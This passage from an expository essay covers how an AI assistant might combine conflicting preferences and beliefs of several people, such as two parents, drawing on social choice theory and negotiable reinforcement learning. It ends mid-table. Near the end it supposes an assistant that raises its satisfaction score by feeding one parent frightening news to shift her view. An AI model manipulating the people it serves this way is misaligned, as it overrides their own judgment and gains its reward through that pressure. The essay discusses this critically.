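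Ruth has now won a second dispute as a result of the first. Repeating the step with other possible rankings shows that she wins every pair, including the one that may have begun as a tie. If the assistant had sided with Daniel at the start, he would win every pair instead. So with two parents, any procedure that meets the other four requirements must always follow the same parent's ranking.

A designer has to give up one of Arrow's requirements or use information that he left out, such as how strongly each member feels. But a single-agent model that consists of a ranking cannot give up Social Ordering. With separate models for Ruth and Daniel, the assistant could rule out having no limit and report that the parents disagree about the other options.

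### The discursive dilemma

Groups have to combine judgments as well as preferences, and judgments are logically connected. For example, a hospital ethics committee might have to decide whether to treat an unconscious patient. Its three members all accept the hospital's policy, which is to treat if and only if the treatment would help and the patient would have consented.

| | Would treatment help? | Would the patient have consented? | Treat? |
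|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a committee's policy is to treat a patient if and only if the treatment would help and the patient would have consented. Even when every member applies this policy correctly, a majority may think the treatment would help, a majority may think the patient would have consented, and a majority may still oppose treatment. A machine that represents the committee by its majority judgments would then represent an agent that accepts both conditions for treatment but refuses to treat.

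Legal scholars first noticed this pattern, which they called the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. A majority may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority may find that the defendant's conduct was a breach, while only a minority finds both. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons about connected questions.

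They also asked whether some rule other than majority voting could avoid it. They assume that the members judge at least two basic propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the rest). The group's judgments should have the same three properties, and the rule should meet three conditions:

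- **Universal domain:** it accepts any combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it gives the same result if the members swap their judgments.
- **Systematicity:** it treats every proposition in the same way, so that the group's judgment on each depends only on the members' judgments on that one.

List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all these demands for a group of two or more.

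The committee's votes prove this for three members. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. Two members accept that the treatment would help, two accept that the patient would have consented, and two deny that both are true. The rule must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent. If the rule rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions hold, and deductive closure then requires it to accept each condition, which contradicts its rejection of them.

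If one of two parents accepts a proposition and the other denies it, the proposition and its negation have one supporter each. The rule must then either accept both, which is contradictory, or reject both, which leaves the question open.

List and Pettit's result resembles Arrow's, but it concerns linked questions rather than rankings of options. Their follow-up paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, argues that neither theorem is a trivial consequence of the other.

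Rules of conduct can also fail to combine. In *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022) look for a common ground, which is a set of rules that keeps every stakeholder's rules at least in weakened form. In their example, one stakeholder wants a robot to call the police about any illegal activity, and another wants it to alert the parents if a child is involved. The robot is not allowed to do both. The second rule is more specific, so it can serve as an exception to the first, and the robot calls the police only when no child is involved. If the second stakeholder wanted the parents alerted about any illegal activity, neither rule would be an exception to the other. Ozaki and colleagues call this a conflict and prove that rule sets containing conflicts may have no common ground.

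### Voting on the reasons or on the result

List and Pettit compare two procedures that a committee could use. In a conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on whether to treat the patient, and the hospital does not treat. In a premise-based procedure, they vote on whether the treatment would help and whether the patient would have consented. The policy then determines the decision from those two votes, and the hospital treats the patient.

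Under the premise-based procedure, the hospital has reasons that fit its decision and that it can apply to the next patient. But it treats this patient even though two of the three members think it should not, each for a reason that would be sufficient under the hospital's own policy. If the hospital uses the conclusion-based procedure instead, it follows their verdict but cannot justify it. When relatives ask why it refused treatment, it cannot say that the treatment would not help or that the patient would have said no, because a majority rejected each of these explanations.

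Another of List and Pettit's examples shows a drawback of the premise-based procedure. Three employees own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three reject the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so a premise-based procedure would have the company make the sacrifice anyway.

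Premise-based voting also gives members a reason to misreport their views. Member 2 thinks the treatment would help but opposes it because the patient would not have consented. If Member 2 falsely votes that the treatment would not help, that premise loses by two to one and the hospital does not treat. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Member 2 can vote against treatment without misreporting anything.

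The conclusion-based procedure seems safer for a treatment that cannot be undone, because it requires at least two members to be satisfied on both benefit and consent. The case for voting on premises is stronger for routine decisions that the hospital must explain and repeat. A software designer may choose between the two procedures without realising it. A model that stores the committee's answers about benefit and consent and applies the policy itself will recommend treatment, while one that stores only the committee's verdicts will recommend against it, even though the votes are the same.

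The members could also get round the theorem by talking until their views can be ordered along a line. List and Pettit show that majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of members if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle. The committee cannot form such a line because a different member is alone on each of the three questions. Each of them would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. If Member 3 became convinced that the treatment would help, the line would be possible and the majorities would agree on treatment. Discussion might achieve this, but nobody can guarantee it.

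The committee could also require more support before it accepts a judgment. If there are *k* linked questions, the group's judgments are always consistent when each needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. For three questions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so all members of a three-person committee would have to agree. The committee would then have no view on benefit, consent or treatment. List and Pettit warn that most groups with such a rule could not get anything done. If the hospital reached no decision, it would in effect withhold the treatment.

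Finally, the group could give one person or a small body the authority to settle the matter, which sacrifices anonymity.

### The case for group agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that, despite these results, a group with divided members can be a single agent, without any mysterious group mind, if its members have organised themselves in the right way. As List summarises their argument in *Group agency and social ontology*, good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups, but group agency still has individualistic foundations.

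According to List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, an agent has beliefs about its surroundings, goals, and an ability to act on those goals in light of its beliefs. A group qualifies if it is organised in a way that produces such beliefs and goals, and its members carry out the resulting actions. It must also be reasonably consistent, or there is no reason to interpret its behaviour as that of an agent. Since majority voting cannot guarantee consistency, the group needs a procedure that sometimes overrules a majority.

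On this view, the premise-based committee is working properly. Its decision to treat depends on the members' views about benefit and consent, not just on their views about treatment, so the hospital can hold a position that most of the committee rejects. List compares how a group's attitudes relate to its members' attitudes with how a person's mind relates to the brain. The members determine the group's position, but nobody can infer it from their opinions on that question alone. If he is right, a single-agent model of an institution can be more accurate than a summary of what its members think, because the institution acts on its own position.

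List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that group agents are real and not just a manner of speaking. Social scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states by treating them as agents with goals. If they cannot explain it otherwise, he argues, we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are agents, just as we believe in gravity because physics needs it. Disagreement among members does not count against this, even if it leads to lasting power struggles, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does. List even describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with a social organisation in place of electronic hardware, which would make a company roughly the same kind of thing as a machine that models it as one agent.

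Some philosophers reply that a full account of the members and their arrangements would explain everything a group does, so there is no need to posit a further agent. List's argument depends on such an account failing to explain everything, and he admits that better science could overturn his argument. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with another approach, the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experimental research on how individuals coordinate their intentions. A couple seems more naturally described as two people coordinating than as forming a third agent.

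A machine's designer has a more practical reason for caution, because an agent's values may not deserve any weight. List deliberately defines agency so broadly that even a thermostat might satisfy the definition, and he separates agency from moral standing. One of his main reasons for recognising group agents is to hold them responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held nobody adequately responsible. List argues that treating the company itself as a responsible agent might have closed this gap. His argument gives a good reason to blame a careless company, but it doesn't justify letting that company's priorities guide a machine.

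A procedure can be consistent without being fair. A company that always obeys its founder is coherent if the founder is, even though only the founder's views count. The employee-owned company is also coherent when it buys the safety guard that none of its owners wants to pay for.

### Companies and hospitals

The defence works best for a company on questions its procedures have settled, such as a board's policy on reporting customers. List distinguishes an aggregate attitude, which summarises individual opinions, as a survey of employees does, from a corporate attitude, which the organisation itself acts on. A group can have corporate attitudes that most of its members know nothing about, as when a state acts on the findings of its intelligence services.

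A group may have no attitude of its own to copy on questions that no procedure has settled. A manufacturer whose departments disagree about the marijuana case is probably an agent in most of its business, but that doesn't mean it has a view on this case. If the designer averages the departments' views, the machine will treat the average as company policy. The designer could ask the board to decide instead.

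A company may also contradict itself by settling connected questions at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they must decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts, although the party's earlier decisions seem to require them. The party then has to overrule this majority or revisit one of those decisions. A board that votes on privacy, safety and costs at separate meetings faces the same problem.

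List allows for some inconsistency of this kind. Individuals are often irrational in particular ways and are still agents, and he holds groups to the same standard. This standard is reasonable for a social scientist who wants to explain a company's behaviour in general, but it works less well for a machine that must act on two of the company's policies when they conflict.

The hospital's position depends on how exact its rules are. If they require the committee to vote on benefit and consent separately, treatment is the hospital's position, and a model that reports this is correct even though only Member 1 agrees. If they specify only that the committee decides, the votes support both treatment and refusal, so a designer who picks one is making a rule for the hospital.

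### Parents without a procedure

List places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a group is an agent. Cooperation and shared intentions among its members are not enough. Striking workers and villagers who jointly provide a public good have both, yet List regards only the individuals as agents. Ruth and Daniel cooperate closely in bringing up a child, but this does not turn their disagreement over 9 pm and 11 pm into a joint view.

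The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that any joint action creates a "plural subject" that can have intentions of its own. List thinks this produces far more subjects than are needed to explain how people coordinate. Even if Gilbert is right and the parents form a plural subject that intends to raise their child well, the assistant cannot infer from that intention when to switch off the phone.

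Some couples do have procedures, such as allowing something only if both agree, or dividing responsibilities so that each decides some questions alone. A couple that reliably followed such a rule could count as an agent on the questions it covers, since List's definition does not require a board or a written constitution. But informal rules may not keep the couple's judgments consistent. Suppose Ruth decides questions of health, Daniel decides whether their child goes to school, and both believe that a sick child should stay at home. Ruth judges that the child is sick, but Daniel disagrees and decides that the child should go to school. The couple's position is now that the child is sick, that sick children should stay at home, and that this child should go to school. They could avoid the contradiction by agreeing that Ruth's judgment about health settles whether the child goes to school,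 but this would take away part of Daniel's authority.

Parents without any procedure still share many views. List describes a common attitude as one that every member holds and that everyone knows everyone holds. If each parent's views are consistent, so are the views they share, and a model limited to these shared views cannot produce a discursive dilemma. Ruth and Daniel's assistant could safely treat them as one agent in ruling out unlimited phone use, while keeping their views on the hour separate.

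People may be wrong about which views they share. List cites research on American campuses, where students believed others were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. The same can happen to a couple. Ruth may accept a camera in the teenager's room because she thinks Daniel wants it, while Daniel accepts it because he thinks she does. They will probably approve the camera if the system asks them for one joint answer, but both can say no if it asks each of them privately.

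## When members disagree about facts as well as values

Because each is wrong about the other, Ruth and Daniel may approve a camera that neither wants. Parents can also agree on an action because they disagree about its effects. A single-agent model handles this kind of agreement badly and may rule out an action that both parents want.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are thinking of moving their child to a new school. Ruth wants a strict school and Daniel wants a permissive one, and each is 90 per cent sure that the new school is the kind they want. Each parent would gain 9 points of utility from the move if right about the school, and lose 11 if wrong. Staying at the present school is worth 0 to both.

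### Expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For Ruth, the expected utility of moving is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 11 = 7. Daniel expects and wants the opposite kind of school from Ruth, so moving also has an expected utility of 7 for him, and they both want to move.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that maximises expected utility and whose members do too. He showed that if everyone uses the same probabilities and the group satisfies the Pareto condition, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

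The argument is easiest to follow if the Pareto condition also covers indifference, so that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's expected utility for an option can then depend only on the members' expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two options has an expected utility halfway between those of the options, both for each member and for the group. For this to hold for every possible gamble, the group's expected utility has to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with fixed weights. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so the designer of a family's assistant would still have to decide how much Ruth counts compared with Daniel.

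The theorem depends on members sharing the same probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the school is strict. Moving is then worth 20*p* − 11 to Ruth and 9 − 20*p* to Daniel. She wants to move only if *p* is above 0.55, and he wants to only if it is below 0.45. No single value of *p* meets both conditions, so they can both want to move only if they disagree about how likely the school is to be strict.

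### An average that overrules both parents

Now suppose the designer represents the parents by one agent whose utility is the average of theirs.

| | If the school is strict | If it is permissive | Probability that it is strict | Expected utility of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | −11 | 90% | 7 |
| Daniel | −11 | 9 | 10% | 7 |
| Averaged agent | −1 | −1 | Any | −1 |

The averaged agent decides against moving, although both parents want to move. Better information about the school would not change its decision, because it loses a point by moving whatever the school is like.

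Different weights can fix this choice. If the designer gives Ruth a weight of 0.6 and Daniel 0.4, and adopts Ruth's view that the school is probably strict, the agent values the move at 0.6 and agrees to it. But suppose the parents then consider sending their younger child as well. Ruth doesn't mind how strict the school is for this child, and would gain 1 point from having both children in one place. Daniel's utilities are the same as before, so he expects to gain 7. Both parents favour the move, but the agent applies Ruth's probabilities to Daniel's utilities, values the move at −3 and refuses.

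To respect every agreement of this kind, an agent would have to judge Ruth's gains by Ruth's probabilities and Daniel's gains by Daniel's. An agent with one set of probabilities can't do both unless it gives one parent no weight.

### The impossibility results

Several theorists have proved versions of this result. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that combines its members' probabilities by one rule and their utilities by another. The rules must work for any beliefs and values the members may have. If all the members hold the same probabilities, the group must adopt them. The group's decisions must also always be Pareto optimal, so no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that under these conditions the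 group's probabilities must always be those of one particular member.

This leaves open whether a designer could find a compromise for one couple without having a rule for every couple. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) addressed this in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*. A Bayesian decision maker holds probabilities, updates them on evidence and maximises expected utility. Suppose two such people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, but agree that at least one outcome is better than another. Then any Bayesian agent that respects all their shared strict preferences must have the same preferences as one of them. A Bayesian compromise between Ruth and Daniel would therefore have to violate some of the preferences they share.

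In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), the same three researchers then let the value of an outcome depend on circumstances, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. They found that a compromise was still possible only under very restrictive conditions.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved similar results for groups of any size. He used the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which rational people may hold different probabilities. Under the ordinary Pareto condition, the group must copy one member. A stronger version also requires the group to prefer an option if at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. No group can then meet the requirements, because a group that copies Ruth would be indifferent whenever she is, even if Daniel has a preference.

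Mongin's results also require the members' views to be affinely independent. Roughly, this means that no member's utilities are a weighted sum of the other members' utilities, and likewise for probabilities. If this condition fails, genuine compromises may exist. The simplest case is a couple who want the same kind of school and disagree only about what a particular school is like. Their assistant can average their probabilities and keep their shared utilities. The parents who both thought that medical marijuana use was nobody else's business, but disagreed about why their teenager smoked, were in this position.

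A single-agent model is safe if the members differ only in their values or only in their beliefs. If they differ in both, the designer must overrule some unanimous preferences, ignore all but one member, or give up modelling the group as one ordinary Bayesian agent.

### Whether such agreement should count

It may be right to overrule a unanimous preference. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for different reasons. The tribute *Philippe Mongin*, published in an economics journal, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

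Mongin argues that someone who judges on a group's behalf needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that the members' preferences alone don't provide one. The judge has to consider why the members hold them. Ruth wants to move because she thinks the school is probably strict, while Daniel wants to move because he thinks it probably isn't. Nobody can accept both reasons, so the assistant has no coherent reason to conclude that moving is best. Mongin assumes that people have reflected on their preferences and can defend them, and attributes the problem to differences in their reasons rather than to irrationality.

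Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) turned this idea into a theorem in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. They applied the Pareto condition only to choices where the members agree on the probabilities of all the relevant events. Under this restriction, the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. If Ruth's and Daniel's probabilities count equally, the group's probability that the school is strict is one half. Moving is then worth −1 however the designer weighs their utilities, so the group stays, which the restricted Pareto condition allows.

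The case for refusing is quite strong in this example. Whatever the school is like, one parent will gain 9 and the other will lose 11, so someone who knew the truth and cared equally about both parents would advise against moving. But that advice depends on comparing one parent's gain with the other's loss. If each parent would lose 8 points instead of 11 from the wrong kind of school, moving would be worth +0.5 to the averaged agent, whichever kind of school it turned out to be. A designer is unlikely to measure a parent's feelings precisely enough to tell 8 from 11.

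One response is to put everyone on the same scale. According to *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Brandl (2021) obtained a result similar to that of Gilboa and colleagues, in which the group rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. If the two kinds of school are each parent's best and worst outcomes, moving scores 1 in total and staying scores 1.1, which still favours staying, but only narrowly. The rescaling also treats the parents' worst outcomes as equally bad, which they may not be.

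People also often make agreements based on conflicting beliefs. Someone who sells a share often thinks it will fall, while the buyer thinks it will rise, and few people would want a machine to stop the sale. A bet between parents about a school is harder to justify, because the child has to attend the school whichever parent turns out to be right.

Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the principle that people's decisions are binding because they have the authority to make them. Voters might vote strategically and unanimously elect a president whom many of them do not prefer, and the result would still be legitimate. If Ruth and Daniel jointly tell their assistant to accept a place at the school, their authority as parents may be reason enough to obey. The objection to spurious unanimity matters more when the assistant has only inferred that both want to move and must decide whether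 moving would be good for the family.

In either case, it would be better to find out what the school is like. The averaged agent has no reason to do so, because nothing it could learn would change its decision. An assistant that stores each parent's probabilities and utilities separately could tell them that they both want to move but expect opposite kinds of school, and suggest a visit. One of them would probably change their mind afterwards, and they would then openly disagree about the question that divides them. An assistant that stores only the two expected utilities of 7 could not tell them this.

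### Combining beliefs as evidence arrives

If the assistant does combine the parents' beliefs by simple averaging, the result can depend on whether it averages before or after new evidence is taken into account. Suppose the school sends a brochure with a long section on detentions, and both parents think a strict school is nine times as likely to send one as a permissive school. By Bayes' rule, Ruth's probability that the school is strict rises from 90 to about 99 per cent, and Daniel's rises from 10 to 50. The average of their new probabilities is about 74 per cent. But if the assistant averages their original probabilities, getting 50 per cent, and then takes account of the brochure, it reaches 90 per cent.

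Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, avoids this by using a geometric average, which multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one. With equal weights, the assistant starts at 50 per cent and reaches 90 per cent whether it combines the parents' beliefs before or after the brochure. Dietrich proved that, under a minimal Pareto condition and a continuity requirement, a group can be fully Bayesian only if it combines values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric average. This makes the group consistent over time, but the averaged agent still refuses to move.

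*Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* questions whether one theorem should settle both what a group should believe and how much each person's interests should count. The first is a question about evidence, and the second is an ethical question. If Ruth used to teach at the school, the assistant should trust her description of it more than Daniel's, but her experience is no reason to care more about her wishes.

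### Negotiable reinforcement learning

Another line of research keeps the unrestricted Pareto condition and finds that a machine must then link the questions of fact and value. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a machine that serves two parties with different beliefs and different utilities. Critch is mainly thinking of rival nations, but also mentions a couple buying a domestic robot. If they can't agree on how it should behave, they may buy one each, and each robot will act for its owner in their disputes.

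A policy tells the machine what to do after every possible series of observations. Each party, or principal, judges a policy by the expected utility they calculate from their own beliefs. Critch proved that at each step a machine with a Pareto-optimal policy must choose the action that maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the principals' starting weights. *P*₁ is the probability, under the first principal's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. *E*₁ is that principal's expected utility from the action, under the same beliefs. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same for the second principal. As observations come in, the machine gives more weight to the wishes of whoever predicted them better. If the principals share the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal, the weights stay the same, and the formula reduces to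 Harsanyi's weighted sum.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide it. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27.

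A robot with fixed weights can't do this. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one-third, halves the cake if her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives her the whole cake if her weight is above two-thirds. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions and could let the colour decide, but Critch and Russell show that at least one person would still expect less than 27.

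The policy that gives each of them 27 is in effect a bet on the colour. Critch proves the general result by imagining a hidden coin. If it lands heads, Alice's beliefs and values are the right ones, and if it lands tails, Bob's are. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two of them exactly when, for some weighting of the coin, it is best for a single agent who does not know how the coin landed. A single-agent model is therefore possible, but the agent is a strange one, because seeing a red cake makes it more confident that Alice ought to have the cake. Critch stresses that the coin is a fiction, and that philosophers often consider it an error to mix questions of fact and value in this way.

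For Ruth and Daniel, a machine with equal starting weights would choose the new school, since each expects 7. Suppose the school turns out to be strict. Ruth gave this a probability of 0.9 and Daniel gave it 0.1, so these become their new weights. Keeping the child there is now worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 11, or 7. If the parents could still return the child to the old school without any loss, a machine that kept equal weights would do so, because staying would be worth −1 under those weights. It would have done the same if the school had been permissive. Before the move, both parents would therefore have preferred the machine with shifting weights.

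Daniel may feel differently afterwards, because the new weights apply to everything the machine does later, including matters unrelated to the school. If a stricter limit on phone use would give Ruth 2 points and take 10 from Daniel, the machine would now impose it, because 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 is 0.8. With equal weights, the same limit would be worth −4.

### The frozen lake experiment

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple machine that acts for two principals and tested it on a simulated frozen lake, where it moves across a grid towards one of two goals. One principal, an optimist, is certain that every move will work and wants the machine to reach the first goal. The other, a pessimist, thinks each move has a 20 per cent chance of failing and wants the machine to reach the second.

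In a trial where moves always worked, the machine first headed for the pessimist's goal. After eight successful moves, it turned towards the optimist's. The pessimist had given each success a probability of 0.8, so eight in a row reduced the pessimist's weight relative to the optimist's to about 17 per cent of its starting value. In a trial on slippery ice, the first move failed. The optimist had considered this impossible, so the optimist's weight fell to zero and could never recover. A parent who claims to be certain about something could lose all influence over such a machine after one observation that contradicts the claim.

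Desai and colleagues also wanted to know what the losing principal would expect, because someone who expects nothing more from a shared machine may stop cooperating. They ran 100 simulations from each point on the machine's route, using the losing principal's beliefs. The pessimist's expectations stayed high until the machine changed direction, then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the optimist's expectations collapsed at the first failure. In a family, a parent in the pessimist's position might not realise how much influence they had lost until the assistant began to side with the other parent.

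### What the result assumes

Critch admits that Pareto optimality is not enough for a fair agreement, since a machine that completely ignores one party can also be Pareto optimal. Like Harsanyi's theorem, Critch's does not determine the starting weights. It also assumes that each principal knows the other's beliefs and still does not want to change their own. This is often unrealistic. If Daniel has visited the school and Ruth has not, she should take his opinion as evidence. Critch suggests that people might trade information for influence over the machine, but leaves to future work both the details and the problem that principals may gain by misreporting their beliefs or wishes.

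Critch and Russell add that principals usually remain in the machine's environment, and that future models should allow them some active control over the machine. Daniel could switch off the assistant once he realises he has lost the bet. If Ruth expects this, the arrangement is worth less to her from the start.

The argument for shifting weights also depends on accepting spurious unanimity as binding, because both parents prefer the shifting policy in advance only because each expects to be right. A designer who agrees with Mongin would not count their agreement as a reason to adopt the policy. Shifting weights seem more acceptable for dividing a cake or the profits of a joint business than for bringing up a child, since a parent's mistake about one school is a poor reason to discount that parent's wishes on everything else.

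*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the more recent methods for combining conflicting preferences. Some maximise a measure of social welfare or imitate bargaining, some balance several objectives, and others treat the parties as players who may misreport what they want. These methods can help when Ruth and Daniel want different things from a school they both understand. But their expected utilities for moving agree, so a method that receives only those utilities has no conflict to resolve.

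## When members change their minds or the group changes

If Ruth and Daniel visit the school and one of them changes their mind, their assistant's model of them will be out of date. Liao and colleagues' 2019 design does not allow for this, because they assume that each stakeholder's values "will not change through the life time" of the machine. Their 2023 design is slightly more flexible. They note that a normative system can change offline when a new ethically sensitive situation arises, just as legislators amend the law when they recognise a new threat. This provision is meant for unforeseen situations, so it does not cover a parent who foresaw the situation and now judges it differently. It also does not settle which member of a family may ask for the amendment.

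Liao and colleagues describe the simplest normative system as a table with one recommended decision for each situation, so a parent who changes their mind about one situation changes one row. A small amendment can have large effects when the system includes constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. If a parent stops classing marijuana as bad behaviour, every rule about bad behaviour stops applying to it, including rules the parent has forgotten writing.

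A model of a family can become outdated in four ways. One member may revise a view, or members may influence each other. People may join, leave or grow up. The group's choice may also reverse even though no member has changed their mind. A single label for the family doesn't show which of these has happened.

### How stable one person's answers are

Even one person often answers the same moral question differently a few days later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered.

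The larger study had 52 people in its final analysis. They gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed an answer.

Haste does not seem to explain this, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. On the controversial pairs, a person's answers varied most when the two patients scored nearly equal by that person's own weights.

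Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to the repeated pairs changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Simple models had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for people whose answers were unstable than for those whose answers were stable. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but they admit that a record of choices does not show how or why a person changed.

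Both studies lasted about two weeks and concerned imaginary strangers, so they are a poor guide to how a parent's views change during a child's adolescence. They are better evidence that a questionnaire filled in once can mislead. Suppose Ruth and Daniel lean the same way on a hard question, and each gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The probability that they give different answers on any one day is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 per cent. If they lean opposite ways, they will seem to agree just as often. Asking each parent on three separate days and taking each one's majority answer would reduce the probability of either error to about 10 per cent.

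A shared account makes a changed answer harder to interpret, because the new answer may come from the other parent. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models agreed on about 80 per cent of the pairs when they were fitted to the same person and about 73 per cent when they were fitted to different people. Some of the disagreement between a person's sessions comes from the fitting, since models of a simulated person who always followed one rule agreed on only 89 per cent. An assistant that compared this month's answers with last month's would still struggle to tell whether a parent had changed their mind or handed the tablet to their partner.

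### Influence between members

People who live together also change each other's positions. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies agents that repeatedly revise their positions while observing one another, though their underlying preferences stay fixed. The agents are mainly AI models trained by separate institutions, but the mathematics would apply to any group that behaved in the same way.

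In one version, each agent moves towards what it prefers but stays close to the average position of the agents it pays attention to. Each agent judges the options by a fixed outside standard. Vojnović proves that the agents all end up at the option with the highest weighted sum of their preferences. An agent's weight is its influence divided by its reluctance to move away from the average. Influence depends only on attention, and an agent has more of it when other influential agents pay close attention to it.

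Suppose Ruth reconsiders the phone limit by giving 60 per cent of her attention to Daniel's position and the rest to her own, while Daniel gives 20 per cent of his attention to Ruth's position and the rest to his own. Daniel then has three times as much influence as Ruth, 0.75 against 0.25. Suppose also that Ruth values 9 pm 4 points more than 10 pm, Daniel values 10 pm 2 points more than 9 pm, and they are equally reluctant to move. If they counted equally, 9 pm would win. Under Vojnović's formula they both settle on 10 pm, because 0.75 × 2 is more than 0.25 × 4. The assistant then sees two parents who agree, although nobody decided that Daniel should count three times as much as Ruth.

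Ruth's change of position may still be a good thing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. Daniel may have given Ruth a good reason, or she may just be tired of arguing. A preference ranking looks the same in both cases because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, it records what a person prefers but not why.

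### A machine that changes the views it serves

The assistant can also put pressure on the family. Edelman and colleagues give the example of companies tuning recommendation systems to keep people on a platform, which can trap users in compulsive scrolling. A model that learns from behaviour then treats the scrolling as evidence of what they want.

Suppose an assistant must decide whether to turn on a camera in the hall. Ruth rates having the camera at 2 and having no camera at 7. Daniel rates them at 8 and 5. Leaving the camera off wins by 12 points to 10. But the assistant also selects Ruth's local news, and a month of burglary reports would change her ratings to 7 for the camera and 2 for no camera. The camera would then score 15. If the assistant is designed to maximise the parents' total satisfaction, by whatever ratings they hold at the time, it will score higher by frightening Ruth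 than by respecting her view. It could do this without intending to manipulate her, just by learning that burglary reports tend to come before high scores.

Disagreement increases the danger. While Ruth and Daniel want different things, any choice disappoints one of them, so changing one parent's mind can raise the score more than any choice about the camera. The person whose mind is easiest to change may be the youngest family member or the one who worries most. A single rating for the family would rise from 12 to 15 without showing that Ruth had reversed her position.

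The designer could judge every outcome by the ratings the parents gave at installation. Showing them burglary reports would then gain nothing, since the camera would still be worth 10. But this assumes fixed values again, so the assistant would refuse to turn on the camera even after a real burglary had changed Ruth's mind. Asking Ruth whether she endorses the change is only a partial solution, because once frightened, she will probably say she used to be naive. Edelman and colleagues hope richer models of people's values will help distinguish the two cases, but they concede that such models are still mostly theoretical. A simpler precaution is to prevent any component that benefits from the parents' approval from choosing what they read about the question.

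### When members trade places, leave or grow up

The three adult children who monitor their mother could vote on whether the system should track her phone.

| | First child | Second child | Third child | Result |
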